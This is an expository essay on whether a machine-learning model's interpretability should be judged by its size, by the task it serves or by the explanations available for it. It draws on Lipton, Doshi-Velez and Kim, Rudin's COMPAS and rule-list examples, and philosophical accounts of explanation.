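# Should a model's interpretability be judged by its complexity or by the task it serves?

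## The question, the three answers and the terms they use

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it produced a particular output. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which leaves open what to examine when judging whether a model is interpretable. Some researchers count the model's parts. Others measure how well people work with the model. A third group accepts a model of any size as long as users can get good explanations of its outputs. The disagreement matters because lenders, hospitals and courts already use predictive models, and a model can meet one of these standards while failing another.

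Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan based on a model's output. The model could be a linear score on five features: three points for every 10,000 of yearly income, two for each year in the current job, one for each year since the applicant opened their oldest account, minus five for each recent late payment, and minus two for every 10,000 of debt. An applicant who earns 40,000, has been in their job for two years, and has a six-year-old account, three recent late payments and debts of 20,000 gets 12 + 4 + 6 − 15 − 4 = 3 points, and the bank requires 10. The model could instead be a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the applicant, with several thousand nodes (each node is either a question or a final answer). Or it could be a neural network, which passes the applicant's figures through layers of weighted sums, with a separate tool that lists the features that counted most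 against the application.

The applicant wants to know why the bank refused and what would change the outcome. With the linear score, the applicant can work this out by arithmetic. With one late payment instead of three, they would have gained 13 points and got the loan. With the tree, the applicant needs only the dozen or so questions on the path their own application followed, and can ignore the thousands of other nodes. With the network, the applicant gets the tool's list and has to trust that it matches what the network computed.

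A loan officer has a few minutes per file and wants to catch the cases where the model has gone wrong, for example because the late payments were the bank's own error. The score or the tree path would be enough for that, and the tool's list might be. An auditor wants to know whether the model treats some group of applicants worse than others across all applications. The auditor can read five weights in a minute, but the weights alone will not show whether years in the job is standing in for age. One path through the big tree is nearly useless to the auditor. So the question "is this model interpretable?" may not have a single answer for all three people.

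### What a trained model is, and how people count its size

A trained model is a function that takes an input, here an applicant's figures, and returns an output, here a prediction about repayment. The bank then applies a cut-off to that prediction. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) describe this formally in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*. In their account, some unknown process *f\** links inputs to correct outputs, and a learning algorithm uses past examples of both to find a function *f* that approximates *f\**. They want *f* to come from a family of functions that people can read. Such models are "interpretable by design", meaning that the builder accepts constraints, such as few features or short rules, so that people can read the model itself. The opposite is a black box, a model whose workings the user cannot see or that is too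 large for a person to follow.

Model complexity is a count of a model's parts, and what counts as a part depends on the type of model:

- For a linear model, *s = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ*, people usually count the weights *w* that are not zero. The bank's score has five.
- For a tree, they count the leaves (the final answers) or all the nodes. If every question has two possible answers, a tree with *L* leaves has exactly 2*L* − 1 nodes.
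- For a list or set of if-then rules, they count the rules and the attributes that each rule mentions.
- For a neural network, they count connections or parameters. A network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 2,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 12,100 connections, and that is a tiny network.

Even within one type of model, one reasonable count of complexity can fall while another rises. *Feature construction using explanations of individual predictions* (2023) reports rule models before and after adding constructed features to the data. On a dataset about cars, the average number of rules fell from 80.6 to 28.4, but each rule became harder to read because the average number of attributes per rule rose from 4.3 to 7.4.

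The problem is worse across model types. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, point out that such numbers are generally useful only for comparing models of the same class. They propose a common unit called "decision complexity", the smallest number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction on a new case. They count features for a simple linear model, connections for a neural network and all nodes for a tree. The count for trees seems inconsistent with the definition, since a prediction on a new case uses only the nodes along one path.

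The gap between the tree and the path is large in practice. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, grew trees on public datasets with a well-known tree-learning program. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, compared trees from CART, a standard algorithm, with a new type of tree in which one question can have three or four answers.

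| Tree | Leaves | Questions on one path | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending data | 254 | at most 14 | Izza and colleagues |
| Bank data | 734 | at most 19 | Izza and colleagues |
| Letter data | 2,429 | at most 46 | Izza and colleagues |
| Telescope data, multi-way tree | 77.0 (mean) | 3.6 (mean) | Park and colleagues |
| Telescope data, CART | 14.8 (mean) | 4.0 (mean) | Park and colleagues |

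The lending tree contains 253 questions, but no applicant goes through more than 14 of them. The telescope trees are harder to compare with a single number because total size and path length rank them in opposite orders. The multi-way tree has about five times as many leaves as the other tree but slightly shorter paths. Each of its questions takes a little more reading, so its advantage in path length may be smaller than it looks. Park and colleagues hold that no single global measure of complexity can fully capture how interpretable a tree is, and they report both measures.

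Path length can overstate how much a user has to take in. Izza and colleagues discuss a small tree that predicts whether people will play tennis. One of its paths tests for high humidity and then for an overcast sky, but the overcast sky alone determines the prediction. In the larger trees that their program built, on average 46.9% of paths included at least one condition that was unnecessary for the prediction.

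The auditor has more reason than the applicant to care about the whole tree, but perhaps less than one would expect. According to *XAudit* (2022), the number of queries an auditor needs grows, in the worst case, with the number of nodes in the tree. But on a credit dataset, an auditor given explanations needed only about 17 queries on average for a tree of 234 nodes, compared with 176 for random testing. Only three of the nodes involved the feature the auditor was checking.

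### Transparency, and explanation after the fact

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying in what sense. He distinguished three notions of transparency, by which he meant some understanding of a model's mechanism.

Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. The bank's score clearly qualifies. The tree is a harder case because, as Lipton noted, the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of a path. Simulatability may therefore come in two kinds, one that depends on the model's total size and one that depends on the work needed for a single prediction. The bank's tree would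 be too large to meet the first standard but would meet the second.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, as "three or more late payments" does. A model built on obscure, heavily processed inputs is not decomposable, even if it is very small. Lipton also warned against reading too much into individual parts. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

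Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. Deep learning had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. Such a guarantee matters to an engineer who retrains the bank's model every month, but little to the applicant.

Post-hoc explanation instead uses a separate method to account for the model's outputs after training, often without showing how the model works. The account may be a sentence, a picture, a list of influential features or a set of similar past cases ("we also refused these applicants"). This lets the bank keep an accurate black box and explain it afterwards. But an explanation can be plausible and wrong, especially if its designers have tuned it to please its audience. Its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, is therefore important.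 Lipton noted that people are interpretable only through post-hoc explanation, if at all. He drew on these distinctions to argue against ranking whole types of model by their interpretability.

### Three levels of evaluation

Deciding whether a given model is interpretable takes a test as well as a definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted such tests into three levels, which differ in cost and in how directly they reflect real use.

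The most direct method is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. The bank would give its loan officers real files and the model, then record whether they caught more bad decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that such a study needs a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but a simplified task, so lay volunteers can take the place of experts. Experimenters might show volunteers two explanations and ask which is better. They might provide an explanation and an input and ask volunteers to predict the model's output, which directly tests simulatability. Or they might ask what would have to change in the input to change the output, which is close to what the refused applicant wants to know.

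Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a formal stand-in for human performance, such as the number of non-zero weights or the depth of a tree, and involves no people. It is inexpensive, and an algorithm can optimise for the stand-in. But Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this method most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in. For example, halving the number of leaves in a tree is evidence about its interpretability only if someone has shown that fewer leaves help.

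### The three views

On the complexity view, a model's form and size determine its interpretability, regardless of who uses it. The five-feature score is interpretable, but the big tree and the network are not. The tool attached to the network doesn't change this, since the network is as large as before. If this view is right, people should do better with smaller models on almost any task, and the ranking of models should stay the same when the audience changes from applicants to auditors. The view has considerable practical appeal because a developer can measure a model's size before anyone uses it, and can train the model to be small. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) extended the idea to deep networks by fitting a decision tree to a network's predictions and using the tree's average path length as the measure of the network's complexity. The view's weakness is that complexity can be counted in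 different ways, and it is hard to see how to choose between leaves and path length without asking what the reader of the tree is trying to do.

On the task view, a model is interpretable only for a given purpose and audience, and the test is how well those people do that task with it. People who hold this view should expect the ranking of models to change from one use to another. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesized that it depends on whether the user needs general patterns or the reason for one decision, such as a rejected loan, on how much time the user has, and on what the user already knows. An expert may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms familiar facts. Size still matters on this view, as one of several influences on performance. If experiments showed that the smallest model worked best for every task and audience, the task view would not exactly be false, but it would have no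 practical use, because counting a model's parts would give the same rankings for much less money. Good performance also does not always show understanding, because a loan officer who simply copies an accurate model will do well without understanding anything about it.

On the explanation view, a model's interpretability depends mainly on the explanations that users can obtain, even if the model itself is too large to follow. In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton notes that a refused applicant might want an explanation to help with the next application or to contest a decision that rested on a false premise. Neither requires reading the whole model. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, observe that an overwhelmingly large tree can still yield short and truthful explanations. For example, comparing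 two neighbouring leaves with different outcomes shows the small change that would have moved the applicant from one to the other. If the explanation view is right, users who have a faithful explanation of a large model should do about as well as users of a small model, and unfaithful explanations should do harm. Its proponents need to explain how anyone can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones when the model is a network rather than a tree. They also need to address the needs of auditors, for whom a true explanation of one case may be of little use.

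Whether someone considers the big decision tree interpretable is probably the best single test of which answer they accept. It is not interpretable if the standard is node count. If the standard is the task, it may be interpretable enough for the applicant but not for the auditor. If the standard is explanation, it is interpretable wherever a short and true account of the decision is available.

Many authors combine these positions. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept size as a measure once experiments have backed it. Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension, and that one must always ask to whom a model is meant to be clear. Jo and colleagues propose a universal count and in the same paper call interpretability "often context dependent". Izza and colleagues measure a tree's interpretability by how succinctly it explains a given prediction, so they also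 count parts, but the explanation's parts rather than the model's.

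## Arguments from machine-learning practice

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against explaining large models after the fact. She argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that are interpretable by design, because explanations of black boxes are unreliable and people rarely need a black box. For certain high-stakes decisions, she proposed a possible rule that no one may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

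### Why Rudin distrusts explanations of black boxes

Rudin uses "explanation" for a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. If the second model reproduced all of it, it would equal the original, and no one would need the original. An explanation that is simpler than the black box must therefore be wrong for some inputs. Suppose a bank explains its network with a short list of rules that agrees with the network on 90% of applications. On the other 10%, the rules give a different decision from the one the bank made.

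Rudin thinks it is a more important problem that a second model may use different features from the black box even when it matches the black box's outputs almost perfectly. For example, models that predict re-arrest usually depend on age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly, but both features are correlated with race in the data. A second model could therefore predict the black box's outputs fairly well from race, and a defendant would be told "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black" even though the original model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

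Explanations can also leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photo of a husky, one for the evidence that it is a "Siberian husky" and one for the evidence that it is a "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the image matter to the output but not how the network uses them.

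### The three-rule list and COMPAS

Rudin's main example of a model that needs no explanation is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
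- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule is included only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best possible list is hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

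COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On the same data, the two models have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also makes data-entry errors more likely. If people mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one error.

This comparison is good evidence that the extra factors add little accuracy. It is weaker evidence about large machine-learning models, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would count as interpretable if its owner published it, so it seems to be a black box because of secrecy rather than complexity.

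Rudin has broader grounds for calling it a myth that accuracy requires complexity. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a model that people could read as a whole, and found no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on those data. In her earlier work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Her team gained more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and starting again.

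Her claim is mainly about structured data, which means tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of late payments. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages on images, where the raw inputs are pixels.

### Why simple, accurate models often exist

It may seem lucky that three rules can match 130 factors. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a reason to expect it. They study the "Rashomon set", named after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. It contains every model *f* in some large class that does almost as well as the best one:

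error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + θ.

With θ = 0.01, the set holds all models whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best model's. If the set makes up a large share of the class, accurate models are common and probably include some of the small models in the class.

Semenova and colleagues calculate an artificial case in which the simple models are a random selection from the larger class. If the class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are nearly optimal, 526 simple models are enough to give at least a 99% chance that the best of them performs about as well as the best model overall. If only 0.1% are nearly optimal, it takes 5,156. Real simple models are not a random selection, so the paper also gives more natural conditions. The error must change smoothly as a model's predictions change, and every complex model must have a simple model close to it.

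No one can measure the relevant set exactly, because it depends on data no one has seen yet. But running several standard algorithms on a dataset gives an easy clue to the set's size. If they perform about equally well without overfitting, the set is probably large, and it is worth looking for a simple model.

This seems to happen often with data about people, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces it to randomness in the outcomes. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on things that no database records, such as whether they find a job. Such noise makes complex models fit accidents in the training data, so they do worse on new cases. Analysts who notice this when testing on held-out data switch to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models is nearly optimal. When the researchers added noise to real datasets, the usual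 testing procedure chose shallower trees. They also found the larger share of good models in simpler classes on 19 datasets. This would fit the re-arrest example, since 130 factors cannot do much better than three rules if much of the outcome is random given the available data.

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that a simple model that does well on existing data is not necessarily the best choice when conditions change. They work out when a linear model will predict better than a flexible one in a new setting. Suppose the link between debt and default is a straight line plus a bend, and that in a new region the line is the same but the bend is only 40% as strong. The linear model leaves out the bend, so its error is 0.4 of the bend's original size. The flexible model includes the full bend, so its error is 0.6,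 and the linear model predicts better. The flexible model would predict better if the bend kept more than half of its strength, and being linear gives a model no particular protection if the line itself changes.

All these results concern whether a simpler model can be accurate. They do not show that people can read it, because "simpler" here means only that the model comes from a more restricted class.

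### Rudin's own definition of interpretability

Rudin's paper is the natural starting point for the complexity view, though she holds a qualified version of it. She calls interpretability "a domain-specific notion" and says it cannot have an all-purpose definition. In her account, an interpretable model usually has a form constrained to be useful to someone or to respect known facts about the domain. For tables, having few features is often a good measure, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. For images, she thinks counting pixels makes no sense.

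Rudin's example for images is a neural network that classifies birds. It compares parts of a new photo with parts of training photos, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues derived it from. Judged by its number of parameters, it is as much a black box as they are, but Rudin considers it interpretable because the comparisons it displays are part of the calculation that produces its output.

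Rudin applies the same standard to a large rule set. A lender might refuse a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, for example "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". As with the path through the bank's big tree, a refused applicant needs to see only the condition that applied to them. This is close to the explanation view, except that she wants the explanation to be a piece of the model, not a separate approximation of it.

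It can be hard to tell whether a built-in explanation meets that standard. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that researchers have often presented models as inherently interpretable and later found their explanations unfaithful. The best-known case is attention, in which some language-processing networks compute a weight for each word. The weights seem to show which words mattered, but several studies found that they did not show this faithfully. This doubt does not arise with a three-rule list, but it may with the bird network, which learns for itself how to judge the similarity between two image parts.

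### Lipton's case against ranking types of model

Rudin compares particular models, but many people rank whole types, with linear models and trees as the most interpretable and neural networks as the least. Lipton had argued against this two years earlier. People have limited memory and patience, so a large enough model of any type becomes unreadable. A linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. This is an objection to ranking by type, and someone who judges interpretability by counting a model's parts could agree with it.

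Lipton's other points are harder to reconcile with judging interpretability by complexity. To match a deep network, a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs, whereas the network can use raw or lightly processed ones that people can understand individually. Lipton cites his own work on clinical records, in which linear models came close to the networks only when they used features that no longer had an intuitive meaning. Choosing the linear model may therefore mean simpler arithmetic but less meaningful inputs. Which of the three kinds of transparency matters most depends on what someone wants to find out.

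A worked version of Lipton's flu example shows how readable weights can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people face a flu season, and that 800 of the older group but only 200 of the younger group are vaccinated. These made-up figures give the share who catch flu:

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 20% | 30% |
| Younger people | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone | 17% | 14% |

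A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +3 percentage points, as if the vaccine caused flu. If the builder adds age, the weight becomes −7.5 points. The first model has fewer parts and is easier to simulate, but a doctor would be more likely to draw a false conclusion from it.

Rudin could reply that both weights are faithful to what their models compute, and that the mistake is reading a weight as a fact about vaccines. She does separate understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. That seems right, but it limits the benefit of a small model to people who want to know what the model will do. People who want to learn about flu may learn more from a larger model that includes the right features.

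### Whether a partial explanation can be true

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong works for an explanation meant to replace the whole model, but not for one that covers only some inputs. The statement "the network refuses everyone with three or more recent late payments" cannot replace the network because it doesn't cover other applicants. It could still be exactly true of the people it covers, and it is far shorter than the network. The same is true of the single condition that Rudin would show to a refused applicant.

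Someone has to check that the statement is true. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures. In their example, a model labels a landscape photo "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency is the share of photos with that same explanation that get the label "savannah". Sufficiency is the share of all photos containing a zebra that get the label, including those for which the model gave another explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". If 1,000 applicants have three or more recent late payments and the bank's network refuses 970 of them, the statement about late payments has a sufficiency of 97%.

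Both measures depend on who the applicants are. An explanation of an animal recogniser can safely leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia, and the bank would likewise have to retest its explanations if it entered a new market. The check also requires explanations that recur, because there is nothing to compare if every applicant gets a unique one.

These measures address the claim that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, but not Rudin's point about race, because they compare explanations only with the model's outputs. If race and criminal history were closely enough correlated, an explanation that cites race could score well on both measures even if the model never used race. How much this matters depends on the user. An applicant who wants to know what the bank will decide next time can rely on any rule that predicts the network's decisions, at least while the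 correlations hold. A defendant who wants to challenge the grounds for a prediction needs to know what the model used.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate a model's reasoning. People rely on human experts' explanations, which also often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. An approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how an output would change with the patient's data, and so judge how much weight to give that output. The paper cites a study in which radiologists identified lung lesions more accurately with saliency maps, but also acknowledges studies in which explanations made people's decisions worse.

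Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies to Rudin more directly. A small model simplifies the world, and an explanation simplifies a model. Oh argues that people who accept the first kind of imperfect fit have no reason in principle to reject the second. The parallel seems incomplete. Both a rule list and a network can fit the world imperfectly, but a bank that explains a network also has to worry about the gap between the explanation and the network. As a remedy, Oh proposes "bounded factivity", which means that an explanation may be true within limits that its user states openly. Oh concedes that no one has yet turned this idea into measurable criteria.

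Oh's main example is more persuasive than the general argument. Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Post-hoc methods drew their attention to the fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. This gave them a hypothesis, which they had to test separately by measuring the distances. They found that islets lie significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that supplying hypotheses is the most such explanations can do for science, because even a faithful explanation of a reliable model cannot establish on its own how the world is structured. The weights in the flu example have the same limitation.

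Unlike the diabetes researchers, a bank that has refused an applicant may not want to find out whether its explanation is right. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), local explanations are ambiguous enough that a provider can choose one that suits its own goals undetected. At best, outsiders can test whether the explanation is consistent with the decision. This is probably the best reason to prefer models that people can read directly when the provider and the person affected have opposing interests.

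### How current work uses size

Recent work still uses model size to measure interpretability, but more cautiously. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Within each family of models, they use the number of features in linear models and the size of trees as stand-ins for interpretability. They do not rank the families by interpretability, because they see no consistent and objective way to do so, and instead compare them mainly on accuracy.

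Billa and colleagues also do not require a model to be small to count as interpretable. Their list of interpretable methods includes nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar past cases and so have to keep the training data. They include these models because the procedure is transparent, using one of Lipton's three notions of transparency.

In tasks with a numerical outcome, two flexible methods did best. One adds up a separate learned curve for each feature, and the other searches for a formula. In classification tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will default, the methods' results overlapped heavily, with no stable ranking. This is roughly what one would expect if many different models fit such data about equally well. The benchmark compares interpretable methods only with each other, so it does not test Rudin's claim that they can match black boxes. But it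 supports her warning that small models take effort to build, since methods that optimise for models with few parts took significantly longer to train.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, tie interpretability to a model's form and compare it to the length of the model's shortest description. Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable with a different gravitational constant. They reserve "explainability" for a model's scientific content, meaning how well people can connect it to what they already know about the world. The formulas astronomers fit to the density of dark matter halos are short and easy to use, but no one can explain why they have the shape they do. In detailed simulations built on basic physical laws, physicists know where the equations come from but find the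 calculations hard to follow.

Gambhir and colleagues also describe a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of patterns a model can fit. This is compatible with Rudin's claim that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is a myth. A rule list can represent far fewer patterns than a neural network, but those patterns may be enough for a particular dataset.

Some researchers who define interpretability by a model's form still call it subjective and leave it to the user to decide how much a task needs. Physicists who want a fast substitute for a slow simulation can use a black box if it reproduces the simulation accurately and they know where it fails. To claim a discovery, however, they need a model whose workings they can follow and whose content they can connect to existing knowledge.

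## Philosophy of explanation: does complexity make a model harder to explain?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that complexity makes a model's explanations harder to understand but does not make the model harder to explain. People who compare small and large models usually assume that it does. The paper starts from a puzzle about medical AI. Many people believe that accurate systems have to be complex, that complex systems are hard to explain, and that doctors cannot judge whether to trust a system no one can explain. Together, these beliefs imply that the more accurate a system is, the harder it is to tell whether to trust it, even though accuracy should count in its favour. Erasmus and colleagues reject the second belief, on the grounds that an explanation is still an explanation when it is hard to understand.

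### Four accounts of explanation

An explanation has an explanandum (the thing to be explained), an explanans (what does the explaining) and some process that connects them. Philosophers of science disagree about what the connection has to be. Erasmus and colleagues use four well-known accounts:

- **Deductive-nomological:** the explanandum follows by deduction from true premises, at least one of which is a law. A steel ball moves across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close.
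- **Inductive-statistical:** a statistical law makes the explanandum more probable. A patient has breast cancer because she carries a mutated BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk.
- **Causal-mechanical:** the explanans cites the causal processes and interactions that led to the explanandum. A noise disappears because a second sound wave, with its phase inverted, interferes with the first.
- **New mechanist:** the explanans describes entities and activities that regularly produce the explanandum, with no gaps. A cell makes a protein when messenger RNA binds to a ribosome and moves through it, until the ribosome releases the finished protein.

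For each account, they ask what makes something an explanation and whether adding parts could take that away. If a law *L* and an observation *E* together entail *x*, then a hundred more detailed laws that jointly entail *L* will also entail *x* when combined with *E*. Adding friction, the ball's starting distance and the laws of motion to the story about the magnet would make it harder to follow, but it would still be a deduction from laws. Likewise, describing a causal process in finer detail adds causes, and "complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less".

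The inductive-statistical case is less straightforward, because a new fact can lower the probability of the explanandum. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the explanation then becomes less successful but remains an explanation. This seems inconsistent with their own description of the account, on which a gene that made cancer less likely could not explain why a patient has it. But the problem comes from the content of the new fact rather than the number of facts. A long list of facts that each raised the probability would not cause it, so their argument seems to survive.

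According to the indefeasibility thesis, something does not become less explainable when its explanation grows more complex. The thesis covers only additions that are consistent with what people already know. For example, the law that all salt dissolves explains why a particular sample of salt dissolved. Adding that "hexed" salt dissolves too makes the explanation worse, but it is still an explanation. Replacing the law with the claim that only hexed salt dissolves would make the explanation fail, because that claim is false.

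### A small network and a large copy of it

One of their examples is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. Two units between input and output are enough. Unit A passes on the input if it is positive and otherwise outputs 0. Unit B reverses the sign of the input and then does the same. The output is the sum:

|*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

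For an input of −3, A gives 0, B gives 3, and the network outputs 3. A deductive-nomological explanation of this output takes the weights and the rule for each unit as its laws, adds the fact that the input was −3, and deduces 3. A causal-mechanical explanation follows the signal through the units, and a new mechanist one lists the units, what each does, and the start and end conditions. The inductive-statistical account is useful instead for explaining why the network is usually right, with the training procedure and training data as the explanans.

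Suppose a network has 500 copies of A and 500 copies of B, and divides each copy's output by 500 before adding. The number of connections rises from 4 to 2,000. For an input of −3, each copy of B contributes 3/500, and the total is still 3. The deduction is just as valid, but it now has a thousand intermediate results instead of two, which makes it tedious to read.

Erasmus and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a real system that sorts mammograms by breast density. It has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 images. In tests, it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four categories and 87% of the time across two, dense and non-dense. The deductive-nomological explanation of one patient's result would list every weight, every pixel value and the rule that the system reports the most probable category. The list would be enormous, but anyone with access to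 the system could write it down.

The thesis is probably little harmed by the fact that two of the four accounts are about causes, while a network is a mathematical object. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* argues that machine-learning systems are best thought of as noncausal, mathematical objects, and that people should model explanations of them on explanations in mathematics. But it also holds that much of the same theoretical apparatus still applies, and the length of a proof doesn't affect whether it is a proof.

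### Understanding, and how to improve it

According to Erasmus and colleagues, most recent philosophers of understanding agree that to understand something, a person must have an explanation of it. They also agree that the person must stand in some further relation to that explanation, such as grasping it or being able to see roughly what follows from it without doing the calculations. This relation depends partly on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not. It also depends on the explanation's complexity, because people can hold only so much in mind.

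It is therefore a mistake to infer that a network has no explanation from the fact that no one understands it. Understanding requires an explanation, but an explanation can exist without understanding, as any student knows who has copied down a proof before following it. (Philosophers who think that an explanation has to suit the person who asked for it would reject this separation.)

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something people do to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. They sort interpretations in three ways, and the absolute-value network can illustrate all three.

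An interpretation is partial if it keeps part of the original explanation, usually the explanandum. For example, "the input was −3 and the network drops minus signs" is a new explanation of the same output. A shorter deduction from the same premises would also be partial. A total interpretation changes the explanans, the process and the explanandum. If the input is the amount a borrower paid minus the amount due, one could replace "the output is 3 because *x* is −3" with "the payment is off by 3 because the borrower paid 3 too little". Every part of the explanation is then about payments instead of *x*.

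An interpretation is local if it explains only some of what the original explained. "For positive inputs, the network returns the input unchanged" is local, whereas "the network drops minus signs" is global.

An approximative interpretation replaces the network's function *f* with a function *g* that is easier to understand and gives similar outputs, for example with a small total squared difference between them. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best straight-line approximation to the absolute value is the constant ½, which is wrong by ½ at −1, 0 and 1. But near an input of 3, the line *g*(*x*) = *x* is exactly right. This is why many explanation tools fit a linear model around a single prediction but use a tree to approximate a whole network. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the function and changes its form. The absolute-value network is equivalent to a tree with one split,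 which reverses the sign if the input is negative.

None of these methods guarantees success. An accurate tree for a useful network tends to be very large, and a smaller tree is less accurate. So although Erasmus and colleagues removed the trade-off from explanation, there is still one between accuracy and understanding. An equivalent form may not help either, just as a person who understands an English sentence may not understand its translation. Erasmus and colleagues also concede that judging whether an interpretation has succeeded requires some view of what makes explanations understandable, which they leave to the social sciences.

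Interpretability is therefore a property of explanations, and Zerilli (2022) likewise defines it as a property of an explanation rather than of a system or its operations. Under this definition, counting a model's parts cannot determine how interpretable it is, because one model has many possible explanations of very different lengths.

### Prasetya's reply

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya (2022) accepts what Erasmus and colleagues conclude about each of the four accounts, but disputes that these four are enough to support a claim about explanation in general. Erasmus and colleagues omitted the unificationist account, which Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed. On this account, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, give such a pattern. Physicists fill in the masses, positions and velocities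 of some objects and derive the motion of planets, the path of a projectile or the rise of the tides.

In Kitcher's account, a set of patterns explains more if it covers a wider range of phenomena and needs fewer kinds of premise. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that strict rules limit what may fill their gaps. Complexity therefore directly affects how much a theory explains.

Prasetya applies these tests to the mammogram system. It passes the stringency test, since only numbers for pixels may fill the gaps. But it covers only images of breast tissue, and its premises include the weights in all 18 layers. Joining the weights into one premise with "and" would only hide the problem. Prasetya concludes that the system gives no unifying explanation unless someone finds a small set of principles from which the weights follow, and that the same is true of AI systems in general.

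Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, make two replies. First, they argue that Kitcher's explanations are all deductive arguments, and that Prasetya has already agreed that complexity does not stop a deductive-nomological explanation from being an explanation. A derivation that unifies less may contribute less to understanding, but "unimpressive explanations are still explanations". Second, they argue that unification measures the quality of whole theories, and that the theory of neural networks does have some unity. Researchers use the same training methods for many networks, and the design behind the mammogram system can also sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories.

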